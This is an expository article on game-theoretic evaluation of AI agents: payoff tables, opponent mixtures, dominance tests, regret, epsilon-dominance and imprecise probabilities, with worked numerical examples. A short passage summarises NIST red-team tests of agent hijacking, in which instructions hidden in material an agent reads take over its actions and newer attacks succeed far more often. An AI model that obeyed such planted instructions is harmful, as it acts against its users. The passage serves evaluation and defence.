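# Evaluating AI agents against unknown mixtures of opponents: which strategies can be discarded

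## The evaluator's problem: many policies, many opponents, unknown proportions

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal, such as bidding in an auction, playing poker, or answering a user's email. How well it does usually depends on how others behave. A bidding agent earns more against timid bidders than against aggressive ones, and an email assistant that works well with honest correspondents may give away a password when an attacker hides an instruction in a message. People who evaluate agents therefore test them against a set of opponents, where "opponent" covers partners and attacks as well as rivals. They seldom know which opponents the agent will meet in use, and they know even less about how often it will meet each one.

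Some policies are poor choices whatever the proportions of opponents, and an evaluator can leave some opponents out of a test without changing its result. Identifying these policies and opponents saves a good deal of computing time, but a mistake may discard the best policy or hide the agent's worst weakness. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, provides most of the tools for working out what can be safely discarded.

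### The payoff table

A policy, or strategy, is a rule for how an agent acts in every situation it could face. An agent that probes its opponent for ten rounds and then changes its style is following a single policy, because the change is part of the rule. The evaluator's payoff table has a row for each policy, a column for each opponent, and the agent's expected score in each cell.

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) contains a table of this kind for 30 agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell holds the row agent's tournament score against the column agent. The share of games won is a sound measure when every game starts afresh, but poker requires a different measure because players carry their chips from one game to the next. Such tables take a lot of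 computation, since 30 agents make 435 pairings, each pairing requires a tournament, and a change in the game requires a new table.

An opponent mixture is a probability distribution over the columns: it gives each opponent a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A policy's expected score against the mixture is the weighted average of its row. If u(i, j) is the score of policy i against opponent j, and q(j) is the weight of that opponent, then

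score of policy i = q(1)·u(i, 1) + q(2)·u(i, 2) + … + q(m)·u(i, m).

Published benchmarks use this formula, though leaderboard readers rarely see the weights. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 24 games in which the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. For each game, they average a model's results against each type of opponent, then add up these averages, each multiplied by an "opponent-mixture weight". The weights are equal by default.

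Giving every possibility equal weight assumes that all are equally likely, which is often doubtful. *General Performance Evaluation for Competitive Resource Allocation Games via Unseen Payoff Estimation* (2024) makes this assumption about the opponent's decisions because an evaluator who lacks the opponent's algorithm can hardly find out the true distribution. The paper concedes that adversarial algorithms do not decide uniformly, but argues that if the assumption were seriously wrong, its estimates should have been highly inaccurate. This argument applies only to the opponents in the paper's experiments.

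### Four policies and two opponents

A small example illustrates the effect of the weights. There are two opponents, X and Y, and the agent meets X with probability p.

| Policy | Score against X | Score against Y | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 2.5p |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A best response to a mixture is a policy that scores at least as well against it as any other policy. A and D score the same when 4p = 2.5, so A is the best response when p is above 0.625. B and D score the same when 4 − 4p = 2.5, so B is the best response when p is below 0.375. D is the best response between these two thresholds.

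C is never best. It catches up with D only at p = 0.8, where both score 2.5 and A already scores 3.2. When p is below one third C does outscore A, but there it has less than 1.34, far behind D. No single rival accounts for this failure, since A and D each do worse than C against one of the two opponents. At every p somebody is ahead of C, and it is not always the same policy. (The theory of dominance turns this observation into a test that needs no search through the values of p.)

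A is the best policy against X alone and B is the best against Y alone, so an evaluator who ran the two match-ups and kept only the winners would discard D together with C. If the agent then met X and Y equally often, A and B would each average 2, whereas D would have averaged 2.5. This seemingly sensible procedure would therefore lose a fifth of the achievable score.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) has a similar table, with rows that score (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The last row is best against neither column, so a rule that keeps only strategies that are best against some single opponent strategy would discard it. Apt calls the assumption that the opponent plays one definite strategy a "point belief", and treats beliefs that spread probability over several strategies separately. Discarding the last row of his table does not lower the best expected score, because all three rows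 score 1 at an even mixture and one of the first two scores higher at any other mixture. In the running example, the same rule removes D and lowers the best expected score at an even mixture, where D scores 2.5 and A and B score 2.

Evaluators may also be unsure about p. Suppose an evaluator thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) proves that a policy's expected payoff against a probability distribution over mixtures equals its payoff against the mean mixture. The mean here is 0.55, so the best choice is D, although A is best at 0.9 and B is best at 0.2. Keeping only the best policy at each candidate value of p would discard D, repeating the earlier mistake at the level of mixtures. A set of "possible mixtures" should therefore include the averages of its members whenever the evaluator is willing to assign probabilities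 to them.

The reduction to a mean applies to a policy that the evaluator must fix in advance. An evaluator who could learn p before choosing would take A in one case (3.6) and B in the other (3.2), for an average of 3.4 instead of 2.5. Some agents can do part of this learning themselves. In *Learning to Play against Any Mixture of Opponents* (2020), the opponent draws one policy from its mixture at the start of an episode. The agent starts with the mixture as its prior and updates it as it observes play. An agent that recognised X or Y within a few moves and then acted like A or B would need a fifth row in the table, with a score near 4 in both columns. That row would change the verdict on D, because whether a policy can be discarded depends on which others are available.

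### Dropping a row and dropping a column

Removing a row takes a policy away from the agent, or a behaviour off the list the evaluator will study. Removing a column takes an opponent out of the test, but the agent may still meet that opponent elsewhere. Either removal is safe if the best achievable score, or the conclusion the evaluator means to draw, stays the same for every mixture the evaluator still considers possible.

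By this standard, C can be discarded whatever p is, because the highest score at each p comes from A, B or D. D can be discarded only if the evaluator can rule out every p strictly between 0.375 and 0.625, which is one reason even partial knowledge of the mixture is useful. The loss from wrongly discarding a row is limited. Without D, the agent loses at most 0.5, at p = 0.5, and less at any other p.

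Mistakes with columns are harder to bound. A test against X alone ranks A first with 4, then C with 3, D with 2.5 and B with 0. If the agent in fact meets X and Y equally often, the true order is D first, then A and B tied, with C last instead of second. An evaluator who sees only the X column cannot detect this error, and someone who deploys A expecting a score of 4 may get as little as 0.

A blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes tests of agent hijacking, in which malicious instructions in the material an agent reads take over its actions. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model since superseded, was significantly more robust than its predecessor against the attacks from earlier tests. Staff at CAISI, NIST's centre for AI standards, then worked with red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to develop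 new attacks for the upgraded model. The measured attack success rate rose dramatically. The earlier attacks had therefore made the upgraded model look safer than it was. The result does not rank the two versions, because the new attacks targeted the upgraded one.

Which columns matter also depends on the evaluator's purpose. Suppose all four policies score 3 against a third opponent, Z. Leaving Z out cannot change which policy is best, whatever Z's weight, because Z adds the same amount to every row. But leaving it out can change the agent's predicted score, so an evaluator can safely remove Z when choosing a policy but not when predicting performance.

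### Criteria for an unknown mixture

When nobody can supply p, the evaluator needs some rule for comparing whole rows. The question is old. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied various such criteria by way of the axioms behind them, for games in which the other side is nature and has no aims of its own. Four criteria matter most for agents:

| Policy | Average score | Worst case | Largest regret | Exploitability |
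|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 1.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average score is the expected score under equal weights, here p = 0.5. The worst case is the lowest score in the row. No mixture can give a policy a lower expected score, because a weighted average is never less than its smallest term.

Regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available against the same opponent or mixture. The best available score is 4 against both X and Y, so D has a regret of 1.5 against each, but zero against an even mixture. Over all mixtures, a policy's largest regret always occurs against a single opponent. The best available score, plotted against p, is the upper edge of several straight lines, so it never bends downwards. Its distance from any one policy's line is therefore greatest at p = 0 or p = 1.

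With these numbers, D happens to come first on every criterion. Without D, A and B have the best average, but C has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret, even though it is not a best response to any mixture. If the agent can randomise, a fair coin toss between A and B beats C on both of those criteria. Its expected score is 2 against either opponent, compared with C's guarantee of 0.5, and its maximum regret is lower than C's 3.5. An evaluator who cares about the worst case can therefore safely discard C if D remains or the agent can randomise, but should hesitate otherwise.

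Exploitability applies to zero-sum games, in which the opponent gains exactly what the agent loses. It is based on the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only its own. A strategy may be random, and its support is the set of options to which it gives a probability above zero. Apt restates Nash's theorem that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

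In the zero-sum version of the running example, the agent plays D at equilibrium and the opponent plays X with any probability from 0.375 to 0.625, and Y otherwise. The opponent cannot gain by switching because D scores 2.5 against both X and Y, and the agent cannot gain because D is a best response throughout that range. The agent's support is D alone, and the opponent's is X and Y. The agent's equilibrium score of 2.5 is the value of the game, which is the most the agent can guarantee itself. A policy's exploitability is how far its score falls below this value when the opponent plays its best response. The opponent's best response to A is Y, which gives the agent 0, so A's exploitability is 2.5.

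Within one table, exploitability therefore ranks the policies in the same order as the worst case does. In practice the rankings can differ, because exploitability is defined over every strategy available to the opponent, including those the evaluator left out of the table. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both sides have the same options and the value is known to be 0, leaving out opponent strategies can only make a policy look less exploitable than it is.

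The choice among these criteria depends largely on whether the opponents react. A weighted average assumes that p stays the same whichever policy the evaluator picks. That is reasonable for customers who know nothing about the agent, but not for an attacker who can study the agent before striking. Against such an attacker, p drops to 0 if the evaluator releases A, so the worst case is the relevant number. In games with partners, where one side's gain need not be the other's loss, exploitability in this sense does not apply, but the average, the worst case and regret still do.

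### Where the numbers come from

These calculations and the theorems about dominance and partly known mixtures take the table as given, and the theorems hold exactly for any table that meets their conditions. In practice, as *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out, evaluators rarely know the exact payoffs and estimate them from observed play, so uncertainty in the cells ought to carry over into the rankings. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) call a table built from simulations an "empirical game" and list its likely defects: the simulator only approximates the real situation, the table covers only some of the possible strategies, and the scores contain noise. In tournaments, the opponents are whoever enters rather than those the evaluator chooses, so the result depends on the entrants. Adversarial search looks for opponents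 missing from the table by optimising one against the agent. In red-team experiments, people do this search, and NIST argues in a post on red-teaming competitions that security tests have to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new attacks. Records from the field are the most direct evidence about the actual proportions, but they cover only the attackers that someone noticed.

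## Theory: policies that no opponent mixture can justify

Policy C in the running example is never the best choice, whatever the probability p of meeting opponent X rather than Y. No other single policy beats C against both opponents, but a mix of policies does. If the agent chooses between A and D by a fair coin toss, its expected scores are 3.25 against X and 1.25 against Y, compared with 3 and 0.5 for C. Because this mix scores higher than C against both opponents, it scores higher at every p, so an evaluator can discard C without knowing p.

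In game theory, the mix is said to strictly dominate C because it scores higher than C against every opponent. Strict dominance is defined for exact payoffs, so sampling error in the table's cells calls for extra care.

### Pearce's theorem

A strictly dominated policy is not a best response to any opponent mixture. Pearce proved in 1984 that the converse holds in finite two-player games, so every policy that is never a best response is strictly dominated by another policy or a mix of policies. If nothing strictly dominates a policy, at least one opponent mixture makes it a best response, and an evaluator who wants to discard it needs another argument.

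Half of the proof is short. If a mix of policies outscores C against each opponent, it also outscores C against any mixture of those opponents, because the score against a mixture is a weighted average of the scores against each opponent. The mix's score is itself an average of its policies' scores, so at least one of those policies must outscore C against that mixture.

For the other half, Apt gives a geometric argument that he credits to Fudenberg and Tirole. Each policy is a point whose horizontal coordinate is its score against X and whose vertical coordinate is its score against Y. Random mixes fill the area between the points, here a four-sided figure with corners A, D, B and C. The mixes that strictly dominate C lie above and to the right of it. If nothing strictly dominates a policy, the figure does not overlap the quadrant above and to the right of that policy. Both shapes are convex,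 meaning that a straight segment between any two points of a shape stays inside it, and a straight line can always separate two convex shapes that do not overlap. This line cannot slope upwards, because it would cut through the quadrant, so its equation gives non-negative weights to the two scores. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are an opponent mixture against which no policy scores higher than the one under test. For D, the line can tilt anywhere between the two edges that meet there, which gives the range of p from 0.375 to 0.625 in which D is best. With more opponents, the same argument works in more dimensions.

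When the agent faces several opponents at once, the equivalence holds only if the mixture may correlate their choices. Suppose an agent defends against two attackers, each using either email or a web page. Policy G scores 3 when both choose the same channel and 0 when they differ. An email specialist scores 6 when both use email, a web specialist scores 6 when both use the web, and each scores 0 otherwise. A cautious policy always scores 2. If the attackers coordinate, using email together half the time and the web together the other half, G averages 3, which equals the specialists' averages and beats the cautious policy, so nothing strictly dominates G.

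If the attackers choose independently, G is never best. Its score is always the average of the two specialists' scores, so it can be best only where they tie. If independent attackers make the specialists tie, the probability that both attackers use email is at most one quarter, and so is the probability that both use the web. G then averages at most 1.5, less than the cautious policy's 2. A payoff table with one column for each combination of attacks allows for coordination, so a dominance test on it will keep some policies, like G, that an evaluator could discard if the attackers were known to act independently.

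### A linear program that tests for dominance

There are infinitely many mixes to try, but a linear program can search them all at once. A linear program maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints. Let w(i) be the weight that a mix gives to policy i, and let e be the margin by which the mix beats C. The program is:

maximise e, subject to

w(1)·u(1, j) + … + w(n)·u(n, j) ≥ u(C, j) + e for every opponent j,

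w(1) + … + w(n) = 1, and no weight below zero.

Some mix strictly dominates C exactly when the largest possible e is above zero. In the running example there is one constraint for each opponent:

against X: 4w(A) + 3w(C) + 2.5w(D) ≥ 3 + e

against Y: 4w(B) + 0.5w(C) + 2.5w(D) ≥ 0.5 + e

Choosing between A and D with a fair coin satisfies both with e = 0.25, since it beats C by 0.25 against X and by 0.75 against Y. The best mix gives A a weight of 0.625 and D a weight of 0.375. It scores 3.4375 against X and 0.9375 against Y, beating C by 0.4375 in each case. Any mix of A and D dominates C as long as A's weight is between one third and 0.8.

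Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here, solving the dual gives the opponent mixture at which C comes closest to being best. That mixture is p = 0.625, where A and D both score 2.5 and C scores 2.0625, again a shortfall of 0.4375. (This p equals A's weight in the best mix only by coincidence.) The calculation therefore gives the evaluator a mix to use in place of the policy when e is positive, and an opponent mixture that justifies keeping the policy when e is zero, as it is for D.

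Conitzer and Sandholm show that a single linear program can also determine whether a mix weakly dominates a policy, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Testing for dominance by single policies takes even less computation because it only requires comparing rows, but it would not have shown that C is dominated.

### Weak dominance

If we add a policy E that scores 4 against X and −1 against Y, A weakly dominates it, meaning that A never does worse than E and does better against at least one opponent. A scores 4 and 0. The program above gives e = 0 for E because no policy in the table scores more than 4 against X. To detect weak dominance, the evaluator instead maximises the sum of the margins against the opponents, requiring each margin to be at least zero. For E, the maximum is 1, with all the weight on A.

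A second theorem of Pearce's, also for two players, covers this case. Another policy or mix of policies weakly dominates a given policy exactly when the given policy is not a best response to any mixture that gives every opponent a positive probability. E is such a policy because it is a best response only when p is exactly 1, where it ties with A. For every other p, it trails A by 1 − p.

Discarding E never lowers the best achievable score, so an evaluator who only has to choose a policy can safely drop it. Someone predicting another agent's behaviour should be more careful, because an agent certain to meet X has no reason to avoid E.

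Removing weakly dominated strategies can also remove equilibria. Apt adds a third option, Edge, to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If either player chooses Edge, both score −1. Heads and tails each weakly dominate Edge for both players. Yet both choosing Edge is an equilibrium, since neither player can do better by switching alone, and it is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Deleting Edge leaves ordinary matching pennies, which has no equilibrium without randomising.

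### Further rounds of elimination

A first round of strict elimination uses only the agent's own payoffs, so it is safe against any mixture of the listed opponents, including clumsy, malicious or irrational ones. Game theorists usually also remove the strategies that are dominated for the opponent, then test the agent's policies against those that remain, and repeat until they can remove nothing more. This requires a second table with the opponents' payoffs and an assumption about how opponents behave.

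Suppose X always earns the opponent more than Y. The second round then removes Y. Against X alone, A scores 4, ties with E, and strictly dominates every other policy. But if an opponent plays Y anyway, A scores 0, while D would have scored 2.5. An unknown attacker may well play Y, through incompetence or because it wants something that the evaluator's payoff table leaves out.

Each round of elimination requires stronger assumptions. A strategy survives m rounds exactly when it is consistent with rationality and with belief in rationality of order m − 1, an earlier result that Echenique and Friedenberg (2026) restate in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*. In the second round, the agent must believe that its opponents are rational, and in the third, it must also believe that they believe the same of the agent.

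In one of Apt's examples, the "beauty contest", each player submits a whole number from 1 to 100, and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize. Each round of elimination removes the highest remaining number, until only 1 is left after 99 rounds. But if nine players all submit 50, a tenth who submits 1 gets nothing, whereas submitting 34 would win the whole prize. The elimination argument is valid, but its assumptions about the players don't hold for these nine.

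In a finite game, the order in which an evaluator removes strictly dominated strategies makes no difference to the final result. With weak dominance it can decide everything. Another of Apt's examples has two rows and three columns. The agent chooses the row, and each cell gives the agent's score first and the opponent's second:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
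| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

For the opponent, Left weakly dominates both Middle and Right. If an evaluator removes Right first, Top then weakly dominates Bottom, so the evaluator discards Bottom. Removing Middle first makes Bottom weakly dominate Top, so the evaluator discards Top instead.

Hillas and Samet (2014) trace this problem to the elimination process itself, in which a strategy removed early may no longer be weakly dominated given what the players know at the end. In the example, Left was better than Middle only because the agent might play Top. Once Top is removed, the opponent scores 0 whatever it does, so the reason for removing Middle no longer holds. A more cautious rule removes all weakly dominated strategies in one go. Pauly (2018), in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination*, notes that this rule gives a unique result. Here it removes Middle and Right and keeps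 both rows.

Trying every order of elimination is seldom practical. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether any order of weak elimination removes a given strategy is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Pauly reports that the problem remains NP-complete when the game has only two distinct payoff values. Polynomial-time methods exist for strict dominance, and for weak dominance in zero-sum games.

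The extra rounds may also remove little. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) reports that in larger games with random payoffs, elimination hardly shrinks the game, however many rounds the players carry out. Single policies rarely dominate each other even in the first round. If all payoffs are independent, the probability that one policy scores higher than another against all 20 opponents is about one in a million. With 100 policies there are 9,900 ordered pairs, so the expected number of such cases is below 0.01. Mixes dominate more often than single policies do, and payoffs in a real table are hardly independent, since a badly built agent tends to lose to everybody. Real tables should therefore lose more rows than random ones, but strict dominance is still rare when the opponents are many and varied.

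### Mixes of good policies can be bad

Pearce's theorem concerns single policies. A mix of policies can be dominated even if each policy in it is worth keeping. For example, A and B are each best at some values of p, but a fair coin toss between them scores 2 on average against either opponent, while D scores 2.5. An evaluator should keep both A and B in the table, but should not conclude that an agent may randomise between them when D is available.

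Echenique and Friedenberg show that this does not mean that eliminating mixes as well as single policies takes many more rounds. In their example, two specialist policies score (4, 0) and (0, 4) against two opponent strategies, and a safe policy scores 2.1 against both. The specialists each score 4 against a third opponent strategy, and the safe policy again scores 2.1. Any mix of the specialists outscores the safe policy against this third strategy, so no mix is dominated as long as the third strategy is possible.

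However, the third strategy always earns the opponent 0, while a coin toss between the other two earns at least 1, so the first round removes the third strategy. No single policy is eliminated after that, but the second round eliminates every mix that gives positive probability to both specialists. Moving an equal amount of probability from each specialist to the safe policy raises the agent's score against both remaining strategies. Eliminating mixes therefore takes two rounds, one more than eliminating single policies.

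Echenique and Friedenberg prove that one extra round is always enough in finite games. The same holds in infinite games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, provided that the elimination of single policies ends. They also show that a mix needs to be tested only against the opponents' surviving single strategies, which makes the extra round manageable to compute. Inferring an agent's reasoning from its behaviour is still difficult, because an observer who sees it play A cannot tell whether it chose A outright or drew A from a mix that a better-informed agent would have avoided.

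### Epsilon-dominance

Exact dominance is a demanding condition, and an evaluator may prefer to accept a small loss in return for a smaller table. Cheng and Wellman (2007), in *Iterated Weaker-than-Weak Dominance*, introduced a relaxed version that allows this. A policy is epsilon-dominated if the agent can replace it with another policy or mix at a loss of at most epsilon against any opponent. (Cheng and Wellman use the letter delta.)

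D is an example with epsilon equal to 0.5, since it scores 2.5 against both X and Y, while a fair coin toss between A and B scores 2. The evaluator can compute this figure with the linear program for strict dominance by excluding D from the strategies that can replace it, which gives a largest margin of −0.5. The bound also holds for every mixture of opponents, because a weighted average of losses that are each at most epsilon cannot exceed epsilon. Cheng and Wellman establish a similar guarantee for equilibria. If one such strategy is removed, any equilibrium of the smaller game is an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching.

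Losses can add up over several rounds. Suppose three policies score 3, 2.6 and 2.2 against every opponent, and epsilon is 0.4. The first policy can be discarded because the second scores within epsilon of it. The second can then be discarded because the third scores within epsilon of it. Each step loses only 0.4, but the agent has lost 0.8 in total. No one would prune such a simple table this way, but an automatic procedure that uses only the current table could do so with a large one.

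The sum of the losses is an upper limit, and the true loss may be smaller. In the original table of A, B, C and D, removing D causes a loss of at most 0.5. If the evaluator then removes A and uses C in its place, that step adds a loss of at most 1, so the limit is 1.5. The largest actual loss is 1, when the agent meets only X.

The order of removal also matters. Cheng and Wellman point out that the epsilon needed to remove a strategy depends on which ones have already been removed, and they propose greedy heuristics for choosing the sequence. Removing D requires an epsilon of 0.5 while A is still there, but about 0.65 once A has been removed, because only B and C are left to replace it. Removing every strategy within the tolerance at once doesn't solve the problem, because it would delete both of two identical policies, which can replace each other at no loss. It is safer to return to the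 original table at the end and check whether the surviving policies can replace each discarded one within epsilon. If they can, the loss at any mixture of the original opponents is at most epsilon, however many rounds of removal there were.

### Dominated actions in games with hidden information

In poker, a policy is a complete plan for every hand and every sequence of bets. The number of policies grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, the diagram of all possible sequences of moves, so nobody can list them all. Ganzfried (2025), in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore looks for single actions to cut from the tree. Finding a dominated policy does little to identify these actions. A policy that folds a pair of aces and otherwise plays perfectly is poor, but most of its actions also belong to the best policies.

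An older definition treats an action as dominated only if the worst outcome of some alternative is better than the action's best outcome. Ganzfried (2019), in *Mistakes in Games*, found this condition so strict that it is almost meaningless outside very small games. Even folding aces in poker counts as undominated, because in one version of the game folding loses 100 chips, while betting everything may lose 1,600.

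The newer definition compares expected scores, considering only policies that do whatever they can to reach the decision in question and only opponent strategies that do not prevent the game from getting there. An action is strictly dominated if some policy that avoids it scores higher than every policy that takes it, against all those opponent strategies. To test an action, Ganzfried uses linear programming to compute the highest expected score the player can guarantee while reaching the decision and avoiding the action, and the highest expected score the player could get after taking the action if the opponent cooperated fully. The action is strictly dominated when the first score is higher than the second.

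The method runs in polynomial time for two-player games in which neither player forgets what they knew and each sees the other's actions. The players may hold private cards, and the game need not be zero-sum. Games in which an attacker can make hidden moves don't meet these conditions, and Ganzfried leaves them as an open problem.

He tried the method on a form of two-player Texas hold'em in which players may only bet everything or fold. Each player has 169 strategically different hands. The results depend on the size of the players' stacks, which he measures in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets:

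| Stack in big blinds | Outcome of removing dominated actions |
|---|---|
| 8 | Player 1 still has a choice with 84 hands and player 2 with 70; a second round removes nothing |
| 5 | Five rounds leave a choice with 25 and 16 hands |
| 4 | Solved completely after four rounds |
| 3 | Solved completely after two rounds |

Some of these reductions are less safe than others when the opponents are unknown. In the game with eight big blinds, Ganzfried removes player 1's dominated actions before testing player 2's. The 85 removals for player 1 therefore hold against any opponent, but the 99 for player 2 may rely on player 1 avoiding dominated actions. The later rounds in the other games do rely on such assumptions.

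Avoiding dominated actions helps somewhat on its own, at least in a tiny game. The 2019 paper describes a tournament in Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. One agent played at random, another avoided dominated actions and was otherwise random, and a third also avoided actions that become dominated in later rounds of elimination. The other three entrants were equilibrium strategies. The equilibrium strategies did best and the purely random agent did worst, but both agents that merely avoided dominated actions made a profit overall. With a fourth card in the deck, the later rounds of elimination no longer remove anything under the older definition.

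In the same paper, Ganzfried defines a "mistake" as a strategy that no Nash equilibrium includes. Discarding mistakes removes more strategies than dominance does, but it is the wrong rule for an unknown mixture because it can remove the best policy. In the zero-sum version of the running example, the agent's only equilibrium strategy is D, so A and B are mistakes, even though A is the best policy whenever p is above 0.625.

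### Missing opponents

A strict dominance result is guaranteed only for the opponents listed in the table. Adding an opponent can prevent eliminations but never cause them, so an evaluator who omits one may discard a good policy. Omitting a policy can only leave the evaluator with extra policies, because adding one never reverses an elimination.

Suppose that the running example left out an opponent, Z:

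| Policy | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Half A, half D | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Against Z, C scores 3, while the mix that eliminated C scores only 0.5. No other mix can eliminate C either, because C is now the best policy against Z alone. If the evaluator has already discarded C and the agent meets only Z, the best remaining policy is D, which scores 1, or 2 less than C.

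C can be a best response when Z makes up as little as one seventh of encounters. At that share, with X at four sevenths and Y at two sevenths, A, C and D all score 16/7, or about 2.29. An evaluator who is confident that Z, or anything like it, makes up less than about 14% of encounters can therefore still discard C. This threshold can't be calculated from the original table, which doesn't include Z.

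### Moves and policies in repeated play

Another mistake is to apply a result about single moves to whole policies. In Apt's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it earns one point more whatever the other player does.

Suppose the same two players now meet ten times, and the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. An agent that always defects scores 12: 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. Another agent starts by cooperating, then copies the opponent's previous move until the tenth round, when it defects. It scores 21: 2 in each of the first nine rounds and 3 in the last. Against an opponent that always defects, this agent does only slightly worse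 than constant defection, scoring 9 instead of 10.

This is consistent with the dominance argument for a single round, which holds the opponent's behaviour fixed. In the first nine rounds, the agent's move changes what the opponent does next. In the tenth round there is no next move to influence, so defecting is again better whatever has happened before. A policy that cooperates for nine rounds and then defects therefore strictly dominates one that cooperates in all ten. Dominance remains a sound test for repeated games as long as each row of the table is a complete policy for the whole series.

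### Opponents who react to the choice of policy

Comparing complete policies does not help if the opponent reacts to the agent's choice of policy itself. Dominance compares two policies against the same opponent strategy, which assumes that the opponent would not change its strategy if the agent switched policies. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies what happens when this assumption fails. Translucent players believe that if they change their strategy, the others might notice and change theirs in response.

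In their example, two firms decide whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large sum of money p. In the ordinary analysis, suing strictly dominates cooperating. But each firm has to discuss its plan with its board, and the plan may leak. If a firm expects a leak with probability ε, and expects the other firm to sue in response but to cooperate otherwise, suing is worth r − εp. Cooperation is then better whenever εp is greater than r. If r is 1 and p is 20, cooperation is better at any leak probability above 5%.

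The agent can discard a policy regardless of how opponents might react only if the policy is what Halpern and Pass call minimax dominated, meaning that some alternative's worst score is higher than the policy's best score. Any other policy can be justified by the belief that opponents will respond to it in the most favourable way and to every alternative in the least favourable way. Halpern and Pass consider only single policies as alternatives, not mixes of policies. Elimination can continue in further rounds, and its order does not affect the result, but these rounds require assumptions about the other players' rationality.

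C passes this test in the original table of X and Y because its best score, 3, is higher than the highest worst score, D's 2.5. Suppose opponents respond to A with Y, and to B and C with X. The agent then gets 0 from A, 0 from B, 3 from C and 2.5 from D, so C is the best choice even though a mix of A and D strictly dominates it. A policy that scored 2 against X and 1 against Y would fail the test because its best score is lower than the 2.5 that D guarantees.

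Minimax dominance removes so little because it allows for any reaction, including helpful ones. If the evaluator can assume that every reaction is hostile, the worst-case criterion applies instead, and it ranks D above C.

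## Theory: what partial knowledge of the mixture allows

Strict dominance assumes no knowledge of the mixture, but most evaluators know something about it. A company's logs may show that its agent mostly meets opponent X, but not the exact share. Suppose p lies between 0.7 and 0.9. A then scores between 2.8 and 3.6, whereas C scores at most 2.75, D always scores 2.5, and B scores at most 1.2. The evaluator can therefore discard B, C and D, even though nothing dominates B or D when p is unknown.

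If p lies between 0.55 and 0.75 instead, A and D both remain, since A is the best response when p is above 0.625 and D is the best when it is below. B and C can still be discarded because D beats both throughout the range.

These eliminations are reliable only if the range is correct. If an evaluator keeps only A and p is really 0.2, the agent scores 0.8, while B would have scored 3.2. The loss of 2.4 is nearly five times the 0.5 that an evaluator risks by dropping D from the full table. Eliminating strictly dominated strategies carries no such risk as long as the table lists all the opponents.

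A credal set is a set of plausible probability distributions. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) gives the usual reason for using one, which is that a decision-maker often cannot specify exact probabilities but knows bounds on some of them. With three opponents X, Y and Z, for instance, an evaluator might know that X makes up at least half of encounters and Z at most a tenth. The credal set then contains every mixture that meets both bounds.

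An expected score is linear in the weights, so its highest and lowest values over such a set occur at the corners. This means that the evaluator can write a new payoff table with the corners as columns. For p between 0.55 and 0.75, it looks like this:

| Policy | p = 0.55 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 3 |
| B | 1.8 | 1 |
| C | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| D | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Every mixture in the range is a weighted average of these two, so a policy that scores lower than D in both columns scores lower on every mixture in the range. The linear program for strict dominance works on this table without changes. B survived in the original table because it had the top score against Y alone, but the new table has no column so favourable to B.

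### Three rules for a set of mixtures

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several ways of choosing when the probabilities are only partly known. Three of them are elimination rules:

- Interval dominance discards a policy if its highest expected score over the set is below some other policy's lowest.
- Maximality, which Troffaes takes from Walley, discards a policy if some other policy scores higher at every mixture in the set.
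- E-admissibility, which goes back to Levi, keeps a policy only if it is a best response to at least one mixture in the set.

Applied to the four single policies of the running example, the rules give these results:

| Range of p | Interval dominance keeps | Maximality keeps | E-admissibility keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |
| 0.5 to 0.85 | A, C, D | A, D | A, D |
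| 0.55 to 0.75 | A, D | A, D | A, D |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | A | A | A |

Interval dominance is the most cautious rule because it compares scores at different values of p. When p lies between 0.5 and 0.85, it keeps C because C's highest score, 2.625 at p = 0.85, is above the 2.5 that D guarantees, and no other policy guarantees more than D. Maximality compares policies at the same p. It removes C because A scores higher than C at every p in the range, including 3.4 at p = 0.85.

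With p unrestricted, C is also maximal, because no single policy beats it against both opponents. It is not E-admissible, because it is not a best response for any value of p.

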